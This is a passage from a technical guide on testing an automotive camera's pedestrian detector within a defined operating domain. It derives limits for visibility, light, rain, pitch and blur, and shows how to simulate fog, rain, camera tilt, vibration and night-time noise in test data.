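2. Merge records that are identical within the resolution of the recording equipment, so that an aircraft that spent an hour in one condition doesn't count thousands of times.
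3. Put a hill on each remaining inside record. Its width depends on the distance to the nearest other record. Records with close neighbours get wide hills, which close the gaps between them, and isolated records get narrow ones.
4. Compute the score at every outside record. If it is too high anywhere, shrink the hill that contributes most there, and repeat until all these scores are below a chosen maximum.
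5. Use the records set aside in the first step to choose a threshold, for example one that wrongly excludes no more than 10% of future records of the same kind. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches the threshold.

Christensen and colleagues tried this on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they knew. They used 622,110 records for the part that advises pilots to climb or descend. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were in the true domain, compared with 79% of all test conditions. However, at the 10% threshold, the method accepted only 59% of the test conditions in that domain, and only 46% for the part that handles turns. The records did not cover large parts of the domain.

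In another experiment, they removed a region from the vertical part's domain and checked how often each method wrongly accepted conditions from it. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them and the new method 4.2%. Adding records from the region as known outside points lowered the new method's rate to 0.55%. Its advantage over the hull depends on having enough data. In an artificial example with five parameters and sparse records, the region at a fixed threshold of 0.5 overlapped with the true one by at most 3% when the hills had their standard width, compared with up to 59% when they were narrower. The car camera has six parameters, so a small set of recordings could lead to the same problem.

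The method is also harder to apply to cameras in practice, because it can only use visibility in metres as a parameter if someone measured it when the image was taken. The collision-avoidance system receives its operating parameters, such as altitude and speed, directly as inputs.

The method finds where the data are dense, which Christensen and colleagues explicitly distinguish from where the system is safe. The domain therefore includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes harmless ones that nobody recorded. If a fleet recorded only in summer and never encountered visibility below 400 m, the derived limit would be about 400 m, even without evidence that the detector fails at 300 m.

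It makes more sense to set the limits from requirements and use the recorded data to check them. A team can write its table first, then derive a second region from the recordings and compare the two. The team needs more recordings, or simulated data, for conditions that are in the table but outside the derived region. Conditions that the fleet has met but the table leaves out need either a new row or an explicit exclusion.

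### The table for the car camera

The example camera's main requirement comes from the road. It is very similar to one used by Shahbeigi and colleagues, which requires the detector to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 m away. That distance is reasonable for a car driving at 50 km/h. If the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², a cautious value for a wet road, it travels about 14 m before braking and 24 m while braking. It therefore stops after about 38 m, leaving a margin of 12 m.

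The figures below are illustrative. They assume a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree horizontal field of view, so an object one metre wide and 50 m away spans about 33 pixels.

| Parameter and unit | Limits | Five levels | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility (m) | At least 100 | 2,000; 1,000; 500; 200; 100 | Twice the distance at which the camera must detect a pedestrian |
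| Illuminance (lux) | 10 to 100,000 | 100,000; 10,000; 1,000; 100; 10 | From full sun down to a street with lamps; unlit roads are excluded |
| Rain rate (mm/h, averaged over one minute) | Up to 10 | 0; 2.5; 5; 7.5; 10 | Heavier rain may leave standing water, and the assumed braking no longer holds |
| Camera pitch (degrees from the calibrated position) | −1 to 1 | −1; −0.5; 0; 0.5; 1 | At 50 m, one degree shifts the line of sight by 0.87 m, about half a person's height |
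| Vibration blur (pixels of smear per exposure) | Up to 4 | 0; 1; 2; 3; 4 | A pedestrian's leg at 50 m is only about 5 pixels wide |
| Pedestrian distance (m) | 5 to 50 | 10; 20; 30; 40; 50 | The 38 m stopping distance plus a margin; other sensors cover the first 5 m |

Visibility, illuminance and rain come from the road taxonomy, and pitch and blur come from the camera analysis. Each level marks the harder end of a range, so the 100 m level covers visibility from 100 to 200 m. This assumes the detector gets steadily worse towards the harder end, which a few spot checks inside the ranges should confirm.

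The visibility levels are deliberately spaced unevenly. By the usual definition, visibility is the distance at which a dark object keeps only 5% of its contrast against the sky. At the five levels in the table, a pedestrian 50 m away keeps about 93%, 86%, 74%, 47% and 22% of their contrast. Five evenly spaced levels from 2,000 m down to 100 m would give 93%, 91%, 87%, 77% and 22%, so four of the five tests would take place in nearly clear air. Each illuminance level differs from the next by a factor of ten for the same reason.

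Some combinations are unlikely. In full sun the exposure is so short that only violent shaking would smear the image by 4 pixels. A rule allowing at most 1 pixel of blur at 10,000 lux and above would remove 3,750 of the 15,625 cells. But unless the team has measured the blur on a real car, it is better to keep those cells, because wrongly deleting one can hide a failure and testing an unnecessary one takes little computing time.

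The table also needs a list of exclusions: snow, unlit roads, a low sun shining into the lens, and dirt on the glass. ISO requires a vehicle to have a safe fallback for when it leaves its ODD, and also advises testing outside the limits. The car must therefore detect when it has crossed a limit. If it cannot detect that visibility has dropped below 100 m, it will keep relying on the detector in fog where nobody has tested it. A rain sensor could detect rain, but visibility is harder to detect. Ünal and colleagues tested whether general vision-language models could recognise such conditions from camera images.

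## Turning fog and rain into changes in the data

Each row of the camera's table now needs a mapping to changes in the data. For fog, the mapping is a short formula with visibility as its parameter, and a similar formula works for lidar. Rain is more complicated because water in the air and water on the lens change the image in unrelated ways.

### The fog formula for a camera

On the way from a pedestrian to the camera, light passes through fog droplets. Each metre of fog scatters the same small fraction β (beta) of it out of the line of sight, so the share that is left after d metres is

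t = exp(−βd).

The droplets also scatter daylight into the line of sight. Let A be the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. An object exactly as bright as A would be invisible at any distance, so the fog must add as much light as it removes from such an object, which is A(1 − t). A pixel with brightness J in clear air therefore becomes

I = J·t + A(1 − t).

This is known as Koschmieder's law. To use it, a tester has to convert visibility into β. Two pixels at the same distance receive the same added light, so the difference between them shrinks by the factor t. At the visibility distance V, by the definition behind the camera's table, 5% of the contrast remains:

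exp(−βV) = 0.05, so β = ln(20)/V ≈ 3/V.

At a visibility of 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre, and for a pedestrian 50 m away t = exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.223. Suppose the pedestrian's coat has a grey level of 60 in clear air, the road at their feet has 100, and the fog has 220. The coat becomes 60 × 0.223 + 220 × 0.777 ≈ 184 and the road about 193. The difference between them falls from 40 grey levels to 9. At other distances, the same fog gives other results:

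| Distance | Share of light that arrives (t) | Coat (60 in clear air) | Road (100 in clear air) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.74 | 101 | 131 | 30 |
| 25 m | 0.47 | 144 | 163 | 19 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 184 | 193 | 9 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 212 | 214 | 2 |

Since t = exp(−3d/V), only the ratio of distance to visibility matters. The coefficients in *Lost in Fog*, 0.3 and 0.7, are puzzling because they would mean visibilities of 10 m and about 4 m if distances were in metres. They presumably belong to a depth map on some other scale.

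### What the formula needs

The tester first has to estimate the distance at each pixel. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) compared two networks for doing this in Clear2Fog, their program for adding fog to clear recordings. Marigold-DC, which fills the gaps between lidar measurements, was off by about 5% on average. Depth Pro, which uses only the image, was off by about 15%. They still chose Depth Pro because Marigold-DC placed the sky, which returns no lidar echo, only 40 to 50 m away. In fog with 100 m visibility, sky at 45 m would keep about a quarter of its contrast when it should disappear.

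That choice makes sense for the overall look of the image, but a pedestrian test depends mostly on the pedestrian's distance. Placing the pedestrian 15% too far away obscures them as much as lowering the visibility from 100 m to 87 m. A tester with lidar recordings could take distances from the lidar for nearby objects and from Depth Pro for the rest.

Results from simulated fog are harder to interpret without distance data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used drone videos that had no depth maps. In place of measured depth, it used a pattern from earlier work that makes the fog thickest at the centre of the picture and thinnest in the corners. A drone's position in the picture explained less than 1% of the variation in its apparent size, so the pattern gives almost no information about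 real distance. The paper also tested uniform fog of the same average depth. At the thickest setting, the detector's mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for finding objects and placing boxes around them) was 0.022 with the central fog and 0.114 with the uniform fog. Both versions showed the steepest losses in the lighter fog, so that finding seems fairly reliable. The score at any one setting is not reliable, because it depends on how the fog is distributed, and the settings can't be converted into metres of visibility.

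The formula also needs A, the fog's brightness and colour. Taking A from the sky of a clear picture produces blue fog, whereas real fog is nearly neutral because its droplets scatter all visible colours about equally. In more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog, Mohamed and Huang found a brightness range of roughly 163 to 218 on the 0 to 255 scale. Clear2Fog takes a brightness from parts of the picture more than 1,000 m away, limits it to that range, and uses it for all three colours. An error in A makes both coat and road brighter or darker but leaves the difference between them unchanged. The error still affects detection. When Levy Birkental and colleagues tried three values of A, detection got worse as the fog got brighter.

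Using a single value for A is a simplification. *FujinSplat* (2026) measured real indoor smoke and found that the scattered light was not uniform. Fog at night is also lit unevenly, because it glows around street lamps and headlights. The formula is therefore least reliable at 10 lux, the darkest level in the table.

A less visible mistake is applying the formula directly to stored pixel values. The formula describes amounts of light, but most image files store gamma-corrected values, which reserve more of the 256 levels for dark tones. The table above treats its values as proportional to light. If 60, 100 and 220 are instead stored values on the common sRGB curve, the tester should convert them to amounts of light, apply the formula and convert back. This gives 198 for the coat and 201 for the road, a difference of 3 levels instead of 9. Skipping the conversion would give the pedestrian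 three times the correct contrast and make the test too easy.

The same mistake affects measurements of fog. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) found that estimates of β from gamma-corrected values were always larger than estimates from amounts of light. Calibrating fog on ordinary, gamma-corrected image files will therefore underestimate visibility.

The formula multiplies the camera noise in the clear recording by t along with everything else, so distant parts of the picture come out less noisy than they would from a real camera. The tester should add the missing noise back, because only a few grey levels separate the coat from the road.

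### When a uniform blend is good enough

The haze in DeepCert, described earlier, uses the simpler blend

x' = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where C is the haze colour. This is the fog formula with the same t = 1 − ε at every pixel, so it is exact for a scene in which everything is equally far away. In a street, it is wrong almost everywhere. To match the pedestrian at 50 m in fog with 100 m visibility, ε must be 0.78. The car's bonnet, 2 m from the lens, then keeps 22% of its contrast instead of 94%, and a building at 300 m, which should vanish, also keeps 22%.

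For a tight crop around one object at a known distance, the blend works well, and ε converts to visibility through ε = 1 − exp(−3d/V). A failure at ε = 0.4 corresponds to a visibility of about 290 m if the object is 50 m away, but about 59 m if it is 10 m away.

Users can get this blend without noticing, because NRTK's haze tool accepts a depth map but sets every distance to 1 by default. It also takes the haze colour from the picture's average colour, which for a dark street scene would be much darker than fog.

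### Fog in lidar data

A lidar pulse passes through the fog on its way to the object and again on its way back. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, therefore multiply the strength of each recorded echo by

exp(−2αR),

where R is the distance to the object and α (alpha) plays the role of β. At 100 m visibility and 50 m distance, this is exp(−3) ≈ 0.05. About 5% of the echo survives, compared with 22% of the light that reaches a camera from the same pedestrian.

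The fog also produces its own echoes, because droplets reflect part of the pulse back to the sensor. Hahner and colleagues process each point of a clear recording as follows.

1. Weaken the object's echo by exp(−2αR).
2. Compute the fog's echo at every 10 cm between the sensor and the object, and take the strongest.
3. If the fog's echo is stronger than the object's, move the point to the fog's distance, with some random scatter so that the false points don't form a perfect circle. Otherwise leave the point where it is and store the weaker echo.

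The results reproduce a pattern in real recordings. On a road with a hill on the left and open land on the right, false points appear mostly on the right. The hill is close enough for its echo to be stronger than the fog's, while the echoes from distant objects on the right are too weak.

The comparison in the last step is the method's weak point. Hahner and colleagues gave every object the same reflectivity, chosen so that the simulated echoes resembled real ones. In their procedure, the fog's computed echo also increases with the strength of the object's original echo. A dark coat and a shiny number plate at the same distance therefore disappear at the same fog density, although the plate should remain detectable in denser fog. A pedestrian test therefore needs measurements of the visibility at which a dark coat disappears.

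They tested the simulation by training five detectors on simulated fog and running them on real dense fog. At the middle difficulty setting, all five detected cars better than when trained on clear-weather data, scoring 1.0 to 4.6 points higher out of 100. For pedestrians, three improved and two got worse. So the simulated fog has something useful in common with real fog, but the results don't show that a detector fails at the same visibility in both.

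Both formulas assume the fog is equally dense everywhere. *Fog-FWL* (2026) instead simulates patches of fog in front of objects. With patches, the loss depends on the total amount of fog along the line of sight. A patch 10 m deep with a local visibility of 20 m dims a pedestrian as much as 50 m of fog with 100 m visibility. The pedestrian would look the same in a camera image in both cases, but the lidar's false points would appear in different places.

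### One visibility for both sensors

Testing a car that combines camera and lidar requires the same fog in both recordings. If a tester adds fog only to the images, the system may pass because of the lidar alone.

Clear2Fog avoids this by having the user choose a single visibility, V. It sets the attenuation to 3/V for both sensors and the strength of the fog's lidar reflections to 0.046/V. The camera part then applies Koschmieder's law using distances from Depth Pro, and the lidar part applies Hahner and colleagues' procedure using the distances in the lidar recording. Mohamed and Huang produced fog with visibilities of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 300 m for their experiments. People preferred Clear2Fog's images to an older method's in about 93% of comparisons, though this measures only how the images look to people.

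Even with the same V, the camera and lidar recordings aren't fully consistent. Depth Pro may place a pedestrian at 43 m while the lidar measures 50 m, so the camera image shows slightly thinner fog than the lidar data. Clear2Fog also uses the same attenuation for visible light and the laser's infrared light. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) instead uses droplet sizes to compute a separate attenuation for each wavelength. Most fog droplets are larger than either wavelength, so the difference is probably modest, but a tester who needs precise lidar results should check it.

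A simulator gives the exact position of every object, so distances don't have to be estimated. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) presents a dataset of 666 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, each 20 seconds long, half by day and half by night. Every scene has a clear version and three foggy ones, with identical traffic and labels. The foggy versions use attenuation values of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre, which correspond to visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. The paper adds fog to the camera images and lidar data with the same models as Clear2Fog. It leaves the radar data unchanged because fog hardly affects car radar, whose wavelength of about 4 mm is much larger than a fog droplet.

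Because only the fog differs between versions, any change in the results must come from the fog model. A detector trained on clear images scored 0.692 in clear air and 0.561, 0.459 and 0.272 in the three fogs. In the densest fog, the lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 m, where about 1.3% of an echo remains. The dataset labels only vehicles with four or more wheels, so it can't be used to measure how well a detector for the example's car camera finds pedestrians. Its night scenes also use the dataset's single fog brightness, which suits daylight better.

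### Rain in the air

For rain, the parameter is the rate in millimetres per hour. Distant drops merge into a thin haze and nearby ones leave streaks. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, compute the haze with a version of the fog formula in which

t = exp(−0.312 R^0.67 d).

Here R is the rain rate and d is the distance, which must be in kilometres for the figures to make sense. At 10 mm/h, the table's limit, 93% of the light from a pedestrian 50 m away still arrives, the same as in the table's clearest fog (2,000 m visibility). A tester who combines fog and rain should also check whether the visibility figure was measured in the rain. If it was, it already includes the rain's haze, and adding that haze again would count it twice.

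To draw streaks, a program needs the sizes and speeds of the drops. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026) fitted both to measured rain in *GSRAIN*, covering rates from 0 to 13 mm/h. In their model, a drop 2 mm wide falls at about 5.7 m/s. The streak's length is the drop's speed times the exposure time, and its opacity is the drop's width divided by that length. An exposure of 5 milliseconds gives a streak 29 mm long that blocks 7% of the light behind it. At 20 milliseconds, the streak is 115 mm long and blocks less than 2%. The rain mapping therefore has to use the same exposure time as the mapping for darkness. It also depends on the car's speed, which isn't among the six parameters. At 50 km/h, the car moves more than twice as fast as the drop falls.

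Few drops are close enough to the camera to leave a clear streak. With the example camera, a 2 mm drop more than about 3.3 m away appears narrower than one pixel. Tremblay and colleagues calculated that, for another camera, only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more, even in 50 mm/h rain.

Streaks and haze can't explain most of the trouble that cameras have in rain. When Tremblay and colleagues added them to clear images to simulate an extreme storm of 200 mm/h, six detectors lost between 12% and about 30% of their scores. On real rainy photographs from the public driving dataset nuScenes, a detector lost about half of its score. Those photographs show no falling rain, but they are dark and have blurred drops on the lens.

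Wet roads and dim light probably account for part of the loss. Tremblay and colleagues trained a generative network to make dry scenes look rainy, and a detector did about as badly on the network's images as on images with streaks and haze at 100 mm/h. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of wetness because the network also blurred whole images, apparently because it was trained on photographs with drops on the lens. The network also has no setting for the rain rate. Wang and colleagues combine such a network with computed streaks, but only the streaks and haze change with the rate, so a road looks as wet at 2 mm/h as at 10 mm/h.

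### Drops on the lens

A drop on the glass can completely hide or distort a pedestrian, and it stays from one frame to the next. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver-assistance systems, gives each drop a position, size and speed and updates them randomly in every frame. The drops drift downwards, and some merge. Models based more closely on physics trace the light through each drop or compute its shape from gravity and surface tension, according to the overview in *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* (2026). Their optics are better, but they still require the number and positions of the drops as inputs.

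How much water stays on the lens depends on the coating of the glass, the wind, and how recently the lens was wiped or blown clean, so the rain rate alone doesn't determine it. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) lists water-repellent surfaces, sprays and an ultrasonic device that shakes drops off. Two cars driving side by side in the same rain could therefore record quite different images.

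Even for rain in the air, the hourly rate alone doesn't determine how much light is blocked, because drop size also matters. By Wang and colleagues' formula for falling speed, the same hourly amount of water blocks about 3.4 times as much light in 1 mm drops as in 2 mm drops, because the smaller drops are far more numerous and fall more slowly. Test facilities add their own errors. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from the German test site CARISSMA, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. The paper also cites an experiment in which a lidar detected fewer points on a target as the artificial rain got heavier, but regained some at 120 mm/h, probably because the facility had switched to different nozzles.

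Xia and colleagues suggest describing artificial rain by the rain along a sensor's path. They measured drop sizes and speeds at 45 points in a rain field of 2.4 by 7.2 m and compared them with about 10,000 samples of real rain. Along one of the two paths they preferred, the rain was equivalent to 11.54 ± 0.31 mm/h of real rain, but its drops scored only 0.43 for realism, where 1 would be a perfect match. A facility can therefore hold a steady rate and still produce drops that differ from those in real rain.

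For the car camera, a tester can compute the haze and streaks from the rain rate but should handle drops on the lens separately. The team could drive the real camera through rain, record the rate with a gauge, and measure what share of the glass the drops cover. For each rain level in the table, the mapping would then draw a share at random from the measurements taken at that level. This keeps the number of parameters at six, but each cell with rain needs several images because the share varies.

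## Turning camera angle, optics and light into changes in the data

Fog changes the intensity of pixels, whereas tilting the camera mostly changes their position. Shahbeigi and colleagues sort camera faults by whether they change pixels' intensity, position or both. Testers can also use this classification to work out when the labels have to move.

Pitch, vibration blur and illuminance each need their own mapping to changes in the data, but pedestrian distance doesn't, because a car records all five distance levels as it drives towards a pedestrian.

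### Tilting the camera

In the simplest camera model, a point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears at the pixel

u = f·X/Z + c_x, v = f·Y/Z + c_y.

Here f is the focal length in pixels and (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image. With p = (u, v, 1) and P = (X, Y, Z), the two equations can be written as one, Z·p = K·P, where K is the matrix with rows (f, 0, c_x), (0, f, c_y) and (0, 0, 1).

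Now let the camera turn without changing its position. Seen from the turned camera, the point is at R·P, where R is the matrix of the rotation, and at a new depth Z'. Its new pixel p' follows from the same equation:

Z'·p' = K·R·P = Z·K R K⁻¹·p.

Z and Z' only scale the result, and dividing by the third entry removes them. The mapping is therefore the matrix

H = K R K⁻¹,

which contains no distances. A tester can tilt an ordinary photograph without knowing how far away anything in it is, which isn't possible with fog.

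For a camera that tilts down by an angle θ, R has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, cos θ, −sin θ) and (0, sin θ, cos θ). H then moves the image centre, where a level camera sees the horizon, up by f·tan θ. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one degree of tilt moves the horizon by about 17 pixels. The example camera has 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees, so its focal length is 960 / tan 30° ≈ 1,663 pixels, and the same tilt moves the horizon by about 29 pixels.

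The rest of the picture moves by slightly different amounts. The top and bottom edges shift by about 32 pixels, and the corners also move about 6 pixels sideways. A pedestrian 50 m away stands close to the horizon, so shifting the whole picture by the same amount would place them almost exactly right for a one-degree tilt, but not for a ten-degree tilt.

Real lenses bend straight lines, so the tester has to remove this distortion before applying H and put it back afterwards. A tilted camera would also record a strip of about 32 rows that is missing from the original picture. *ArbiViewGen* (2025), which generates driving images from new viewpoints, shows the same gap as black borders after turns of 13.75 to 35 degrees. For tilts of up to one degree, the easiest solution is to crop every test picture, including the untilted ones, to the part visible at all five levels. If the tester crops only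 the tilted pictures, the comparison mixes the effect of the tilt with that of the crop.

### Moving the labels

The tester moves the box marking each pedestrian by applying H to its four corners and drawing a new upright box around the transformed corners.

Leaving the labels in place when the image shifts produces a misleading pattern of failures. Test programs usually count a detection as correct if the overlap between its box and the labelled box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall is about 57 pixels high at 50 m, and one degree of tilt moves the pedestrian by 29 pixels. A perfect detection then scores only 0.32 against the old label, and the program records both a miss and a false alarm. It would still pass at half a degree, with a score of about 0.59, and a perfect detection of a pedestrian at 10 m would pass even at a full degree, with 0.81.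 The detector therefore seems to fail on distant pedestrians at one degree of tilt, which looks plausible.

Tilting the camera doesn't change a pedestrian's distance label in metres, but it can change the distance the system computes. Many systems estimate distance from how far below the horizon a person's feet appear. With the camera 1.5 m above the road, the feet of a pedestrian at 50 m are 50 pixels below the horizon. If the camera has tilted down by one degree and the software still uses the old angle, it places the feet only 21 pixels below the horizon and computes a distance of about 120 m. If the camera has tilted up by one degree, it computes 32 m. The detector can find the pedestrian in both cases even though the distance is badly wrong, so the test should check the distance as well as the bounding box.

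### Moving the camera

When the camera changes position, how far each pixel moves depends on the distance to the object it shows. If the camera moves sideways by b metres, a pixel moves by f·b/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels and Z is the object's depth in metres. With a focal length of about 1,660 pixels, a 1 m shift moves an object 10 m away by 166 pixels, a pedestrian at 50 m by 33 and a building at 300 m by about 6. The mapping therefore needs a depth for each pixel, and errors in that depth put objects in the wrong place.

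Moving the camera sideways also exposes areas that were hidden in the original picture. The edge of a parked car 10 m away moves 133 pixels further than a wall 50 m away, and the original picture contains nothing to fill the gap between them. A pedestrian may have been standing there, hidden and therefore unlabelled. Programs that synthesise new views have to invent this part of the scene. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests such programs at sideways shifts of 1 to 3 m. It measures how many of the traffic signs on a precise map are still detectable in the synthetic view, because the usual image-quality scores often miss distortions of shape.

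The rotation formula is enough for a loose mount. If the camera turns by one degree around a screw 10 cm behind the lens, the lens moves by less than 2 mm, which shifts even an object 5 m away by only about half a pixel. Depth does matter when a manufacturer puts the same software into a van with a higher windscreen.

For a new vehicle, the tester must also decide which camera position to give the software. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, tested networks that plan a car's path directly from camera images, using synthetic views from altered camera positions. Their own planner normally deviated by an average of 0.49 m from the path actually driven. Tilting the cameras by −10 degrees raised this to 0.69 m, and moving them 1 m forward raised it to 6.61 m. The planner also receives the cameras'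 positions as numbers. When Hashimoto and colleagues kept the altered images but entered the old positions, the deviation fell to 0.51 m. The altered images had therefore caused very little of the error, which came mainly from the network's poor handling of correct but unfamiliar position values.

The same change in viewpoint can create two different tests. When the camera is on a new vehicle, the software receives the new camera position along with the new images. When a camera is knocked out of place unnoticed, the software still has the old calibration. The pitch parameter in the example's table describes the second situation, so the test should keep the original calibration.

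### Vibration and defocus

Blur spreads the light from each point over several pixels. The pattern that a single point leaves is called the blur kernel, and replacing every point with that pattern produces the blurred picture. For a test, the kernel's width should follow from a physical quantity rather than being chosen by eye, as it can be in an image editor.

If the camera turns steadily during the exposure, the kernel is a line with a length of

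f × angular speed × exposure time.

When a car camera pitches at 4 degrees per second (0.07 radians per second) during a 33-millisecond exposure, the image blurs by 1,663 × 0.07 × 0.033 ≈ 3.9 pixels, close to the limit of 4 in the table.

If the camera instead shakes back and forth many times during one exposure, the smears add up to a bell-shaped (Gaussian) kernel. Its standard deviation is f·s pixels, where s is the jitter, the typical angular deviation in radians. NRTK's *High-Frequency Vibration Simulation Module* uses a jitter of 5 × 10⁻⁴ radians as a medium setting, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels and 0.83 pixels for the example camera. A straight smear of length L has a standard deviation of L/√12, so the example camera's blur is about as wide as a smear of 2.9 pixels, or roughly level 3 in the table.

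Even textbook formulas need checking. According to pyBSM, the sensor model behind NRTK's vibration tool, the printed jitter formula it draws on has π where it should have π². A tester who copied the printed version would get a kernel about 1.8 times too narrow.

The Gaussian kernel fits only when the shaking is fast compared with the exposure. If cobblestones shake a camera 20 times per second and the exposure lasts 5 milliseconds, each picture covers a tenth of one cycle, so the blur is a short line whose length varies from frame to frame. NRTK's vibration tool also leaves out the rolling shutter. Many camera chips read their rows one after another, so shaking bends upright objects as well as blurring them, and no single kernel can reproduce the bending.

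The direction of the shaking also matters. Vertical shaking blurs a pedestrian's head and feet but hardly affects the sides of the legs. Sideways shaking does the opposite, and at 4 pixels of smear, a leg 5 pixels wide keeps its full contrast across only one pixel. The table doesn't give a direction, so each cell needs pictures with both vertical and sideways shaking.

The geometry of the lens determines how much defocus blurs the image. Light from a distant point enters through the whole aperture, of diameter D, and converges to a point one focal length F behind the lens. If the sensor is a distance δ away from that point, the light forms a spot of diameter D·δ/F. Suppose the example camera has an aperture of 3 mm, a focal length of 5 mm and pixels 0.003 mm wide. If heat moves the lens 0.025 mm out of focus, the spot is 0.015 mm across, or 5 pixels.

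With such a short lens, an object's distance has little effect on the blur. The tips for objects at 10 m and 50 m lie 0.002 mm apart, which changes the spot by 0.4 pixels. One kernel is therefore good enough for the whole picture, and NRTK's *Target Out of Focus Simulation Module* applies one. A long lens focused on something nearby would need a kernel that varies with depth.

The true blur spot is closer to a disc than to a bell curve. *Defocus Aberration Theory Confirms Gaussian Model in Most Imaging Devices* (2026) finds that the bell curve has a mean error below 1% when the camera is focused between 1 and 100 m and the object's distance is within 10% of the focus distance. The overheated lens is well outside this range, so an exact kernel, such as the one in pyBSM, would be safer there.

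Confusing the units is a bigger risk than using the wrong kernel shape. NRTK's focus page gives the blur spot's radius in metres, with 5 × 10⁻⁴ as the medium setting, while pyBSM computes the radius in radians from the aperture, focusing error and focal length. For the example camera, 5 × 10⁻⁴ radians is 0.83 pixels, while 5 × 10⁻⁴ m on the chip is 167 pixels. It's worth blurring an image of a single white dot and measuring the result before running any tests.

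### Night as a noise setting

A camera compensates for darkness with a longer exposure and then by amplifying the signal, so a night picture can be about as bright as a day picture, but with more noise. Simulating night by multiplying every pixel by a small number can therefore make the picture too dark, and it leaves out the added noise.

A camera pixel converts incoming light into electrons and counts them. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so even under perfectly steady light the count varies from one exposure to the next. For events of this kind the variance equals the mean. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count therefore has a standard deviation of √N, called shot noise. No better chip can remove it, because it comes from the light itself. The electronics add read noise, with a standard deviation of r electrons whatever the brightness. The two are independent,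 so their variances add:

noise in electrons = √(N + r²).

The camera then multiplies the electron count and its noise by a gain g to get a grey level. Suppose the read noise is 5 electrons. If 10,000 electrons correspond to grey level 128, then g = 0.0128 and the noise is 0.0128 × √10,025 ≈ 1.3 levels. If the same surface yields only 100 electrons and the camera amplifies them to the same level, then g = 1.28 and the noise is 1.28 × √125 ≈ 14 levels.

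To connect this with lux, the tester needs to know how many electrons the camera collects. Suppose a mid-grey surface yields 0.3 electrons per lux and millisecond, and the exposure can't exceed 33 milliseconds because the camera takes 30 pictures a second. The table's five illuminance levels then become:

| Illuminance (lux) | Exposure (ms) | Electrons | Noise (grey levels) | Smear at 4 degrees per second (pixels) |
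|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 10,000 | 1.3 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 10,000 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 10,000 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 33 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 33 | 100 | 14 | 3.9 |

Dimming the light to 1,000 lux only reduces the sharpness of this camera's images, and dimming it further only adds noise. Since vibration blur is a separate parameter in the example, the illuminance mapping should change only the noise.

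*Lost in Fog* uses a noise setting of 10 for ordinary electronic noise and 70 for a very dark scene. The same arithmetic converts these settings to light levels. On this camera, a mid-grey surface has a noise of 10 levels at about 190 electrons, or 19 lux, which is already the light level of a dim street. A noise of 70 levels corresponds to about 11 electrons, or roughly 1 lux, far below the limit in the table.

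Noise also varies within a single picture, so applying it at equal strength everywhere is wrong. At 10 lux, a dark coat at grey level 20 has noise of about 8 levels, compared with 14 for the mid-grey surface. The coat is still harder to see because its signal is only 2.4 times its noise, while the mid-grey surface's signal is 9 times its noise.

Testers can measure g and r for their own camera. *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, a chapter of an online textbook, measures them from 50 pictures of one motionless scene. Plotting each pixel's variance against its mean gives a straight line with slope g that meets the variance axis at g²r². The method requires pixel values proportional to light, and the line bends near white, where pixels saturate. Near black, values can't go below zero, which cuts off half of the noise and makes the average too bright.

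To darken a recording correctly, the tester converts its values into electron counts and keeps each electron with a probability of, say, 1%. That turns 10,000 electrons with a noise of 100 into 100 electrons with a noise of 10. Dividing the values by 100 instead would leave a noise of 1, which is ten times too low for a night picture.

Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, tested whether a person detector responds to artificially darkened pictures as it does to real dark ones. They took bright raw pictures (the chip's direct output), then reduced the light and set the gain to match pictures of people taken in the dark. The detector's mean average precision was 0.30 on the real dark pictures, 0.31 on darkened pictures with correct noise and 0.33 on pictures that were only scaled. Correct noise brought the score closer to the real one, though the gap was already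 small. Adjusting the gain made a larger difference, as the score was 0.26 without that adjustment.

The comparison supports the method but isn't conclusive. The real and simulated pictures showed different people, matched only by size. The detector also did better on the simulated pictures than on the real ones when detections had to fit the labelled boxes more tightly. Pais and colleagues suggest this is because people draw less accurate boxes on dark photographs, but a remaining difference between the real and simulated pictures could also explain it.

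They also darkened images of 500 brightly lit people step by step. With a fixed gain, the score fell from about 0.30 to 0.06 at 11 electrons and to zero at 3. With the gain raised to compensate, it was still 0.24 at 11 electrons and 0.19 at 2. A test that only darkens the picture would overstate the effect of low light, because the camera's automatic gain largely prevents this failure.

### The order of the steps

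Light from a pedestrian crosses the air, passes through the lens and reaches the image sensor. The camera's software then processes and compresses the image. The mappings have to follow the same order, because most of them change the output of earlier steps.

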